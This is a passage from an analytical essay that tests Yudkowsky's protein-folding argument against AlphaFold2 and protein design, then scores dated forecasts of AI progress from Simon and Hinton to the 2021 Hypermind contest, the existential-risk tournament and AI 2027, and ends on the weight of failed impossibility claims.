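Yudkowsky reports the objections of 2008 from memory, but there is also a written exchange from before AlphaFold. In 2013 he published a paper on how quickly an AI could improve itself. A reader who admitted to not being an expert replied online that the paper needed more complexity theory. The reader argued that the speed of self-improvement might depend on how fast a machine can solve NP-complete problems, a category that "apparently includes protein folding".

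Yudkowsky answered that protein folding could not be NP-hard, because proteins fold and no known natural process solves NP-hard problems quickly. Others pointed out that NP-hardness is a property of a whole class of problems, so it cannot apply to a single event such as the folding of one protein. The proteins that fold in nature are only those that exist, while an AI designing arbitrary new ones might run into the difficult cases.

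One participant then raised the worst possibility, that folding might work like a secure hash. A secure hash scrambles its input so thoroughly that changing one letter gives a completely different output, and the only way to find an input that gives a desired output is to try inputs one by one. Yudkowsky sensibly replied that if folding worked this way, changing one amino acid would produce an unrelated protein, and evolution could never have improved proteins by small steps. Since it did, similar sequences must usually have similar shapes and functions.

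Seven years before AlphaFold2, this was a sound reason to expect that a program could find patterns in protein sequences, but it gave no indication of how accurate such a program would be or when anyone would write it. AlQuraishi, who knew far more about those patterns than anybody in the discussion, still got the date wrong.

The participant who had raised the secure hash also estimated how much computation it would take to design a molecular machine. The estimate started from an enzyme that researchers had designed in 2008 using perhaps 10²⁰ operations. The participant guessed that a molecular machine would need about 100,000 times as many, and concluded that an AI in the 2030s could design one in anywhere from days to twenty years. The factor of 100,000 was based only on intuition, so the time estimate is also a guess.

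The doubts in this exchange were mostly about designing new proteins. One commenter who described existing simulations as ridiculously poor still expected an AI to make good progress on natural proteins, but thought that finding a new protein with a chosen shape might be much harder. In another discussion from before AlphaFold, someone had the impression that folding was mathematically too "horrible" to solve by brute force any time soon. That claim was only about one method and its timing, and it may well have been correct, since AlphaFold2 does not use brute force. People in these exchanges did see complexity theory as an obstacle, but nobody made the flat denial that Yudkowsky remembers from 2008. He may have heard it elsewhere.

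### Learning from data instead of physics

A common objection is that AlphaFold2 did not do what the sceptics had doubted a machine could do. It learned from measured structures and the sequences of related proteins, and did not calculate how the forces on a protein chain balance.

Yudkowsky can answer that his claim was about the result, since he said that a superintelligence would find the structures and left the method open. Specialists had also believed that the result required physics. When CASP's organisers added a category for refining rough predictions in 2008, they assumed that methods based on known structures would reach a limit and that atomic accuracy would require physics or something like it. After CASP14, Kryshtafovych and colleagues wrote that this assumption was apparently incorrect. None of the refined models came close to what AlphaFold2 had produced directly.

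AlphaFold2 also appears to have learned some physics. It is one of the best tools for checking whether a newly designed protein will fold as intended, even though such a protein has no evolutionary relatives to compare it with. couteiral thinks that part of the network works like a learned energy function, which can recognise a stable shape when there are not too many candidates.

Other tests show how incomplete this knowledge is. The enzyme CDK2 holds the energy-carrying molecule ATP in a pocket. Researchers altered the enzyme's sequence, changing every amino acid lining the pocket to glycine, the smallest one, which removed the side chains that hold the ATP in place. They gave the altered sequence to four programs, including AlphaFold 3, and all four put the ATP exactly where it had been before. When the researchers instead used phenylalanine, a bulky amino acid that fills the pocket, the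 programs still put the ATP inside. Their predictions seem to come from memorized examples of where ATP usually goes.

Programs of AlphaFold's type have similar trouble with drug molecules. In the series of compounds that led to the drug candidate doramapimod, two molecules differ only by a methyl group (one carbon atom with three hydrogens), yet one is 250 times as potent as the other. A chemist can explain this difference from the structure, and older physics-based methods can estimate it fairly well. According to couteiral, programs of AlphaFold's type cannot even predict how the molecule's position changes. These programs have no evolutionary record of drug molecules to learn from.

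So the claim that computers cannot predict protein structures is false despite the objection. But the objection matters a great deal for molecular machines, because AlphaFold2 relied on a rich record of solved cases and no such record exists for them. A superintelligence might manage without one, by simulation or by some unknown method, but AlphaFold2's success is little evidence of that. In their overview of CASP16, Kryshtafovych and colleagues identify two promising trends: more data, and the combination of physics-inspired methods with deep learning. The organisers' old assumption may turn out to be right for some of the remaining tasks.

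### Which problem the sceptics meant

The people who argued with Yudkowsky in 2008 may have had a harder problem in mind than the one AlphaFold2 solved. His scenario required proteins that do particular jobs in a complicated chemical mixture. Someone could find this implausible without denying that a computer could predict the shape of a natural protein.

Yudkowsky has more or less conceded this. When a reader pointed out that AlphaFold2 depends on related sequences and would not be good enough for inventing proteins from scratch, he replied that the full problem is even harder. A program would have to take a chemical function as input and return a protein that performs it in a wet environment. He added that this is the version molecular machines require, and that it remains unsolved.

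AlphaFold2 has refuted the sceptics of 2008 if they said that nobody could compute protein structures at all, but not if they were disputing Yudkowsky's scenario. Their exact words would show which they meant, but Yudkowsky does not quote them.

Molecular machines also have moving parts, so a designer needs to know all the shapes a protein takes and how often it takes each. Programs still predict these poorly.

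Yudkowsky also replies that it would have been very odd to say in 2008 that simple learning programs would predict the structures of natural proteins in general, but that even a superintelligence could never design a few specially chosen proteins for use in machines. Anyone who had said this could now claim some credit, he says, but the sceptics' style of reasoning would have led them to doubt the first feat much more than the second.

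This is a fair criticism of the sceptics as forecasters, but it is weaker against the explanation they can offer now. That explanation may be correct even if nobody thought of it in advance, and the poor predictions for RNA are some independent evidence that data is important.

### Protein design as the fairer test

Yudkowsky says his 2008 argument covered only proteins that a designer could choose because they fold predictably. Protein design is therefore a better test of his claim than AlphaFold2.

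The record of protein design supports his reasoning quite well, since designers succeed in large part because they choose such proteins. couteiral reports that when designers began using AlphaFold2 to discard unpromising candidates before making any in the laboratory, the share of designs that worked rose about tenfold within months. It even seems easier to design a protein that binds a given small molecule strongly than to predict how that molecule binds to an existing protein.

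Antibodies are the most impressive case, because they lack an evolutionary record to work from. A first announcement of AI-designed antibodies, in 2023, achieved little in couteiral's judgement. About two years later, four companies independently reported new antibodies with success rates of around 10%, several of them without any round of improvement. AlphaFold 3 can also help choose between candidates. When it compared an antibody that worked with one that failed, it gave the one that worked a higher confidence score 86% of the time.

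These successes have narrow limits. Most antibody designers keep nearly the whole structure fixed and let the program vary only a few loops. In public competitions to design proteins that attach to a target, the best predictor of success was similarity to structures already in the archive. Attaching to a target is also much simpler than acting as a part of a machine.

A success rate of 10% is enough for a laboratory that can test its candidates. If it tests 30 and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. At the same rate, a machine with ten new parts that all have to work the first time would have a 0.1¹⁰ chance of working, or one in ten billion. Even if each part worked 90% of the time, a machine with 20 parts would work only about 12% of the time. A reader replying to Yudkowsky similarly argued that small errors would add up in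 any design that nobody had tested along the way.

A superintelligence might have a much higher success rate than today's designers, and it might choose parts that tolerate errors in one another. Its designs could also fail for reasons that nobody can foresee without an experiment. The record of protein design does not show which of these possibilities is right, because people nearly always tested the candidates and kept the ones that worked.

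Yudkowsky's claim was also less daring in 2008 than it may now seem. Top7 was five years old, and researchers were announcing their first designed enzymes that same year. The doubtful part of the claim was, and still is, the step from single proteins to machines made of many parts.

### A small and orderly class of proteins

Yudkowsky argues that because evolution found useful proteins, the problem must have a structure that a learning program can exploit. The LessWrong essay that criticises him from complexity theory replies that evolution had billions of years and vast numbers of organisms testing variants in parallel, so its success does not show that anyone can solve the problem quickly. AlphaFold2 learned from the sequences that evolution had kept. The essay compares these sequences to what complexity theorists call advice, meaning extra information that a program receives in advance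 and that may have taken enormous effort to compile.

This is a good description of why AlphaFold2 works. It also explains why calling the success "predictable" can mean two different things. For Yudkowsky, it means that folding had to be tractable, while in the essay, it means that a well-sampled and orderly collection of natural proteins had to be learnable.

But the essay also says that a program trained on evolved proteins is guaranteed to fail on any others, and that nobody has solved the real problem. Designed proteins contradict the first claim. They never evolved, yet AlphaFold2 predicts the structures of many of them well, presumably because they are even more orderly than natural proteins. As for the second claim, most random chains of amino acids have no single stable shape, so there is no correct structure to predict. Biologists wanted the structures of proteins that exist, and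 a program that supplies them has solved their problem whether or not it could handle every possible chain.

A designer can choose which chains to use, so Yudkowsky's claim requires only that some class of useful designs is both predictable and large enough to build machines from. Evolution has shown that such a class exists for the machinery of cells, but nobody knows whether one exists for the machines he imagined.

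### How far the lesson reaches

AlphaFold2 disproved any claim that computers could not predict the structures of most natural proteins about as accurately as laboratories measure them, or that such accuracy required simulating the physics. Its success also shows that machines may be able to do a task even when the outcome depends on countless weak forces, so pointing out those forces is not enough to show that the task is impossible.

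Yudkowsky was right that structure prediction was possible, but the case does not show that he can reliably predict when things will happen or what they will require. His forecast had no date, and by his own account he considered this the hardest step for a superintelligence. A specialised program then did it with modest computing power. He too had overestimated what it would require, though this error helps his argument.

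The years since 2020 show the risk of expecting too much from one success. Between CASP15 and CASP16, the top score on GDT_HA, a stricter version of GDT_TS, rose from 71.6 to 77.4, but the targets had probably become easier. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* also checked ColabFold, a convenient version of AlphaFold2 that had hardly changed between the two rounds, and found that its score rose even more, from 64.7 to 72.2. Predictions for single proteins had little room left to improve, but AlphaFold2's success did not carry over nearly as quickly to drug molecules, antibodies and RNA.

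In the dispute over molecular machines, the opponent can fairly cite AlphaFold2 against the sceptic's point about the equations of physics, because a program may not need to solve them. But AlphaFold2 strengthens the sceptic's other point, that nobody has the data, because its success depended so much on data. Protein design would be better evidence for the opponent, and a designed machine with several moving parts that worked without repeated rounds of testing would be better still. Designers have not yet produced one close to the self-copying machine in the dispute.

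## How dated forecasts about AI have scored

In 2020, AlphaFold2 reached a level of accuracy that AlQuraishi had expected programs to reach in the late 2020s. We need dated forecasts to find out whether people usually underestimate how soon machines will improve, because only dated forecasts can turn out too optimistic as well as too pessimistic.

### Optimists with deadlines

In 1965 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do". In 1985 no machine could take dictation from an ordinary speaker or clean a hotel room, and machines still cannot do every job that people do. His 1957 chess forecast, which had provoked Dreyfus, was also too early, but by much less. He had allowed ten years, and it took forty.

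Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped popularize backpropagation, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people "should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that within five years neural networks would interpret X-rays and other scans better than radiologists do, though he allowed that it might take ten.

In 2025 the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, about 55% more than in 2016, and many other American hospitals could not fill their vacancies. AI had also spread through the field, and American regulators had cleared more than 700 AI tools for radiology. Most of these look for one kind of problem in one kind of scan, so a doctor still has to read the rest of the image, advise colleagues and take responsibility for the diagnosis. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about analysing images,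 and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. This is a fair defence of his remark about reading scans, but it doesn't cover his advice about training, which was a forecast about jobs.

Some recent optimistic forecasts have also been wrong. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects what the site calls the loudest public predictions about AI. By September 2026 it had settled five of its eleven forecasts and judged only one correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses were Hinton's forecast, Sam Altman's prediction that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code. Because the site selects loud predictions, which tend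 to be extreme, its results are weak evidence about forecasters in general.

It also counts a forecast that was wrong by months the same as one that was wrong by decades, as Simon's was. According to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), the head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI was generating "pretty much 100%" of the company's code. Anthropic later gave a figure of over 80% for May 2026. At Amodei's own company, then, his forecast was wrong by months.

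### Ninety-five dates for human-level AI

Famous misses are easy to collect but may not be typical. In *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI that two researchers had assembled by searching the literature from 1950 onwards. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range.

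Experts' dates for human-level AI often differed by fifty years. It cannot first arrive in both 2020 and 2070, which means that many of the experts were badly wrong, even if we do not yet know which ones.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested two popular jokes about AI forecasters. The first is that they expect the technology to arrive just in time to save them from dying. The data did not support this, since only 12 of 55 predictions came within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected lifespan. There was more support for the second joke, that AI is always twenty years away. Of 62 predictions in the "expert" group, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 (39%) in the "non-expert" group. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts.

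That conclusion came from a spreadsheet mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority", which could mean an expert trusting intuition or a journalist quoting an expert. As a result, Ray Kurzweil and several others were counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

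| Forecasters | Expected human-level AI in 10 to 25 years | Expected it in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups are small, but their predictions no longer look alike. People working on general AI were the most optimistic and outsiders the least. This may be because people who expect success soon are more likely to enter the field. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that optimistic predictions are more likely to be published. When the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed several dozen computer scientists in the early 1970s, most did not expect human-level AI within forty years. A database of published statements can easily miss such people or, as seems to have happened here, count a whole survey as one prediction.

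The regrouped data do not show which group was more accurate. Only 15 of the 95 predictions had reached their dates by 2012, and all 15 had failed because nobody had built human-level AI. This list could therefore contain only failures by optimists, just as a list of settled claims that machines would never do something contains only failures by pessimists. Armstrong and Sotala noted that the failed predictions resembled the recent ones, with dates a similar distance ahead. But a forecast of human-level AI in twenty years may still be right if it was made in 2012, even though the same forecast made in 1960 was wrong.

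Armstrong and Sotala also doubted the experts because psychologists have found that expert judgement is best on repeated tasks with quick feedback. People who predict human-level AI may wait a whole career to learn whether they were right. Forecasting next year's score on a test is much closer to the kind of task experts can learn.

### The 2021 contest on test scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accurate probabilities. Forecasters predicted the best AI score on four tests as of 30 June in each of the next four years, with $5,000 in prizes for each test. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports the first results.

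On MATH, a set of competition problems, the best score in 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams up to postgraduate level, they expected 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Results on a test of recognising actions in videos were also somewhat better than forecast, but progress was slower than expected on a test that uses small pictures altered to fool the program.

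The forecasters had also given the actual MATH and MMLU scores very low probabilities. Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty they could express, which may explain part of the miss on MMLU but explains little of the miss on MATH. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought that even without the limit he would very probably have given the MATH result less than a 5% chance. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, and they gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed 50.3% even by then.

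The error was so large in large part because of timing, though. The score of 50.3% came from Minerva, a language model that Google announced on the day the question closed. Until then the record had been about 7%. If Google had announced it a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecasters would still have underestimated how fast machines were about to improve, but the contest's results would not have shown this until the following year.

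In 2021 Steinhardt was surprised that Hypermind's forecasters expected a score above 50% on the MATH dataset by 2025, and he thought the forecasts were too bold. Someone told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what machines could do. Barnett (2021) posted the question *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* on Metaculus, with a deadline of the beginning of 2025. The best score by then was 94.8%.

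Forecasters soon adjusted. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts for June 2023, which he later scored in *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023). The top MATH score was 69.6%, slightly below his median, and the top MMLU score was somewhat above his median. The Metaculus crowd did about as well, but Hypermind's forecasters again put MMLU far too low. The last median for June 2023 on Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* was 76.3%, so by then the crowd was too optimistic about MATH. These are only two tests, and Steinhardt scored his own forecasts, but the results suggest that forecasters were not bound to repeat the error of 2021.

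### The mathematics olympiad and later panels

The largest comparison of experts with skilled general forecasters ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In it, 169 people forecast dangers to humanity and tried to persuade one another, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Some were experts in fields such as AI or nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people chosen for their record of accurate probability forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers.

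The table shows the average probabilities that each group gave to what AI systems then achieved, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
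| Gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These outcomes were far from independent, because better language models raised every one of the scores. The superforecasters' probabilities therefore can't simply be multiplied together, which would give a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four outcomes would happen. It is safer to treat the table as one large surprise about language models than as four separate failures.

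The medal was a less sudden advance than the probabilities make it seem. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* argues that the problems the systems solved in 2025 were of easy to medium difficulty, and that AI could already solve such problems. The one hard problem was exceptionally hard, so observers learned little from the systems' failure to solve it. Epoch AI thinks the medal mainly showed that the systems had become more reliable. The forecasters of 2022 had failed to foresee three years of progress, most of it made before the olympiad began.

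The same people were too optimistic about climate technology, so general pessimism about technology does not explain the errors in their AI forecasts. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median forecasts were 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts.

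Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not beat extending the trend. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about slow changes or rare events that did not happen.

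Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither group had substantially changed the other's mind.

A newer panel also underestimated AI progress, on a smaller scale. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts to predict the best AI system's score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports a median forecast of 14% for 2026, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

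GPT-5.2 reached this level almost five years early, but on a section of only 15 problems. It solved five of them, while 14% would have been about two. A reader replying to the institute also pointed out that earlier models had each solved one problem, for a total of three different problems. The number of problems that AI systems had collectively solved therefore rose by less than the top score did.

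On a podcast in 2025, the statistician Nate Silver predicted that AI would take 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and the economist Tyler Cowen predicted one or two. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* compared superforecasters with language models using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.2², or 0.04, if it happens and 0.8², or 0.64, if it does not. Lower scores are better. Superforecasters averaged 0.081 and the best language model averaged 0.101.

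In February 2026 the institute reported that the median superforecaster expected AI to win by 2028, though Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* disputes the institute's summary of the survey. By July, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), the institute had concluded that AI agents were probably level with skilled forecasters. "Level" means only that the test could not detect a difference, not that there is none. The blog's writer also works with a company that makes such agents. Even so, Cowen's guess looks far better than Silver's.

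Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts by several groups against the previous 18 months. In his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Todd includes himself among those who expected too little, although critics had accused his March 2025 article of falling for hype. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster writes that by early March 2026 her January forecast of AI time horizons for the year already looked too low. Both articles cover a short period of rapid AI progress, and the most optimistic people will look best in any such period.

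### AI 2027 and the cost of being early

In early 2025 five researchers published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate programming, then AI research, and become superintelligent during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, two of them (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, something the scenario expected to take a year would take about eighteen months. In July 2026 they revised the figure to about 75% after a preliminary look at newer data.

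The figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo got between 58% and 66% when they grouped related predictions before averaging. Counting every prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures, which are less favourable to their own scenario. They also judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on schedule, although it is easier to be generous when judging predictions without numbers.

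The scenario clearly overestimated how much AI was helping programmers in early 2025. Its writers explain on the AI Futures Project's blog that they set the figure too high because they did not yet know the results of an experiment by METR, in which experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools. The programmers had expected the tools to save time, and afterwards they still believed they had.

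*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than has occurred, but its errors so far are small compared with those of people who expected little progress. If AI advanced at 75% of the predicted pace, a milestone forecast for two years away would take two years and eight months, so the scenario would be wrong by eight months. A sceptic who had said ten years would be wrong by more than seven years. This comparison applies only to milestones that machines have reached or are clearly approaching. The dates for the scenario's most important claims, about AI taking over research and becoming superintelligent, have not yet arrived. Observer reports that its authors now expect AI with general human abilities between 2029 and 2032.

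People who make detailed predictions every year often expect things too early. The *State of AI Report*, an annual survey of the field, grades its own predictions, and its *Predictions* concludes that they have been wrong about timing more often than about direction. In 2023, it predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion training a single model within a year. Nobody did in that year, but companies later spent more than that. Its hardware predictions scored 44%, with half marks for those that partly came true.

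### Test scores and effects in the world

These cases may suggest that people underestimate how well machines will do on tests and overestimate how much this will change. Steinhardt's contest and the olympiad are examples of the first error, and radiology and shopping are examples of the second. Observer reports that a trial letting Walmart customers buy through ChatGPT had disappointing results. However, about half the users of Walmart's own app have tried its built-in assistant.

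Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* goes against both halves. It analyses forecasts for 2025 that 421 people made around the beginning of that year.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is the level of a human expert) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
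| SWE-bench Verified, real programming problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, computer-security problems | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Share of Americans naming computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five tests, too high on one and too low on the other two. Faulty problems may partly explain their overestimate for SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI doubted this because it thought only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. But OpenAI's later audit found serious flaws in about 82 of the 500 problems, and a perfect program might fail many of those.

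The forecasters were furthest off on revenue, a real-world effect of AI that they underestimated. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. Many expected revenue to double or triple, but even triple the corrected figure is $19.2 billion, far below the actual result. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could help someone make biological or similar weapons, and OpenAI did raise it. However, they overestimated public concern.

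The respondents were an unusual group. Most had heard of the survey through an AI newsletter or posts on X, about three-quarters had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. They may have predicted test scores well because they were more optimistic than the tournament's participants, because forecasting one year ahead is easier than forecasting three, or because they had seen how fast scores had risen since 2022. The survey results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

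The suspected pattern holds for some groups and some years, but not in general. Its second half also groups together different effects. Companies and individuals bought AI services faster than even enthusiasts expected, while forecasts that machines would replace a whole profession, or do people's shopping for them, were too early. A customer can start paying for a chatbot in a minute, but replacing radiologists requires a machine that does everything they do, and hospitals, patients and regulators willing to rely on it.

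### Forecasts that are still open

Metaculus also asks when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a system must pass a typed-conversation test, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of an American college-entrance exam, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from less than 100 hours of play. In July 2026 the median forecast from roughly 1,800 people was August 2028, later than it had been in August 2025.

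A later forecast date doesn't establish that earlier forecasts were too optimistic. Until a system passes all four tests, it shows only that the crowd has changed its mind. If people always think an event is two years away, its forecast date moves back by a year every year, so a date that moves back more slowly than that is still getting closer. The date also depends on when somebody gives a single system all four tests.

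In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert expects artificial general intelligence in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, assuming that it comes before 2100. To qualify, a machine has to outperform nearly all professionals in every occupation that is not mainly physical. The 2022 tournament gives little support for moving these dates earlier on the grounds that such panels have underestimated test scores. Its participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views about long-term dangers, so it did not show whose view of the distant future to trust.

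### Long-range forecasts of other technologies

Researchers outside AI have had more time to check forecasts, but much of the old material is unusable. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of forecasts reaching at least ten years ahead. He found that most were little help in judging how well people can forecast that far ahead, because the forecasters seldom stated their claims precisely or gave probabilities.

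In a well-known 1967 list, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener named 100 innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us about the Future?*, Richard Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them to have come true in time, but about 80% of those in computing and communications. Albright attributes their greater success to components that kept getting cheaper at a steady rate. Kahn and Wiener were much too optimistic about technology as a whole, so their list helps balance Clarke's collection of pessimists.

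On energy, the experts in Meng and colleagues' comparison were mostly too pessimistic, whereas the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture. Sales of solar panels and batteries were already growing, while machines for capturing carbon from the air were still rare.

The choice of cases can make forecasts look biased. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to date scientific advances made after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.4's dates were on average 9.5 months too late, and the older GPT-4o's were 36 months too late. But every advance in the collection had happened by March 2026. A sensible forecaster allows for the chance that an advance will take much longer, so their dates will look too late when the test includes only advances that have happened.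 Armstrong and Sotala's settled predictions had the opposite fault, because they included only dates by which nothing had arrived.

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An Examination of Factors Affecting Accuracy in Technology Forecasts*, compared ways of making forecasts. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, were the most accurate about when something would happen, and short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts' predictions were the most likely to come true eventually, which matches AlQuraishi's experience with protein structures. That is an easier standard, since a prediction that comes true twenty years late still counts.

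## How to weigh past failures against an argument for impossibility

A prediction that a machine will do a task "one day" sets no deadline, so it can come true after twenty years or two hundred. A claim that no machine will ever do the task can be proved false at any time, but no amount of waiting can prove it true.

### Why every settled "never" was false

Popper based his account of science on the asymmetry between proving a general claim and refuting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* illustrates this with the claim that all swans are white, which one black swan refutes but no number of white swans can prove.

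Popper thought that a scientific claim has to risk being wrong. By that standard, someone who says "never" is making a more scientific claim than someone who says "one day". But taking this risk makes sceptics look bad in the historical record. Suppose people make 100 unproven claims that machines will never do something, and 10 are true. Once machines have done everything they can do, the record will contain 90 refuted claims and no confirmed ones. If 80 are true, the record will contain 20 refuted claims and still no confirmed ones. To find out whether the sceptics were usually right, one has to count the claims that have not been refuted.

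Perpetual motion is a good reason to disagree with Popper's further view that evidence can never make a general claim even probable. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the law of conservation of energy implies that every perpetual-motion machine will fail, and inventors have tested this prediction many times.

Suppose we think there is a 20% chance that some feat is impossible, and that if it is possible, each serious attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the feat is possible, 300 independent attempts will all fail only about 5% of the time. So if they all fail, the probability that it is impossible rises from 20% to about 84%. This evidence comes from the failed attempts, so years in which nobody seriously tries add none. In practice, many attempts use the same method, and their failure is weak evidence about other methods.

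### Memorable cases and doubtful quotations

Lists of bad predictions add a further bias, because their compilers choose the most embarrassing cases. They leave out correct claims of impossibility, such as the claim that a perpetual-motion machine won't work. After a famous success, people also look for those who had doubted it, but few look up old doubts about machines that still don't exist.

Many of the best-known quotations are not genuine. According to *Who said that?*, a slide from the computing association USENIX, Thomas Watson of IBM said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers, Bill Gates said in 1981 that 640K of memory ought to be enough for anybody, and Charles Duell, the head of the American patent office, said in 1899 that everything that can be invented has been invented. There is no good evidence that any of them said these things.

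In *Our Daily Bleg*, Fred Shapiro, the editor of *The Yale Book of Quotations*, quotes IBM's explanation of Watson's remark. In 1953 Watson's son told shareholders that the company had shown its plans for the IBM 701 to about 20 possible customers. It had expected five orders and received 18. The "five computers" may therefore come from a sales forecast for a single expensive machine. The earliest source Shapiro found for the famous wording was a 1981 book of wrong predictions, although the German magazine *Der Spiegel* had told a similar story in 1965. A biography of Watson from the IEEE Computer Society calls the quotation "probably apocryphal".

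The retired librarian Samuel Sass (1989) traced Duell's remark to the same 1981 book in *A Patently False Patent Myth*. The book gave no source for it. A 1984 collection copied the remark and cited the 1981 book, and when Sass asked a company that had used it in advertisements for its source, the company referred him to these two books. Duell's real report for 1899 asked Congress to help improve the patent system and showed that the number of patents had risen by about 3,000 in a year.

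According to the blog post *a fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (2005), Kevin Maney, a journalist who had written a book about Watson, checked about half a dozen famous quotations of this kind and found that only one was real.

The quotations on the slide would be poor evidence about what machines can do even if they were all genuine, because none of them is a claim that a machine will never do a particular task. Four of the five are about what people would want or need, such as a film producer's question about who would want to hear actors talk. The fifth, Duell's supposed remark, is about inventions in general.

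Even when a quotation is false, someone may have held the view it expresses. In 1946, for example, Charles Galton Darwin, the head of Britain's National Physical Laboratory, wrote that one computer might be enough for the whole country. But anyone who uses such claims as evidence should check the original text. Even careful writers can slip, as when Armstrong and colleagues begin their classification of predictions with an unsourced remark by an unnamed Boeing engineer. The engineer supposedly said that nobody would ever build a plane bigger than one that held ten people.

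### What an unbiased sample would need

To find out how often claims of impossibility are true, researchers would have to record them before anyone knew the outcome. For each one, they would write down the exact task, the standard of success and the reason for the claim. They would also need a rule for choosing claims, such as taking every one that appears in certain journals in a given year, so that they did not pick only the memorable ones.

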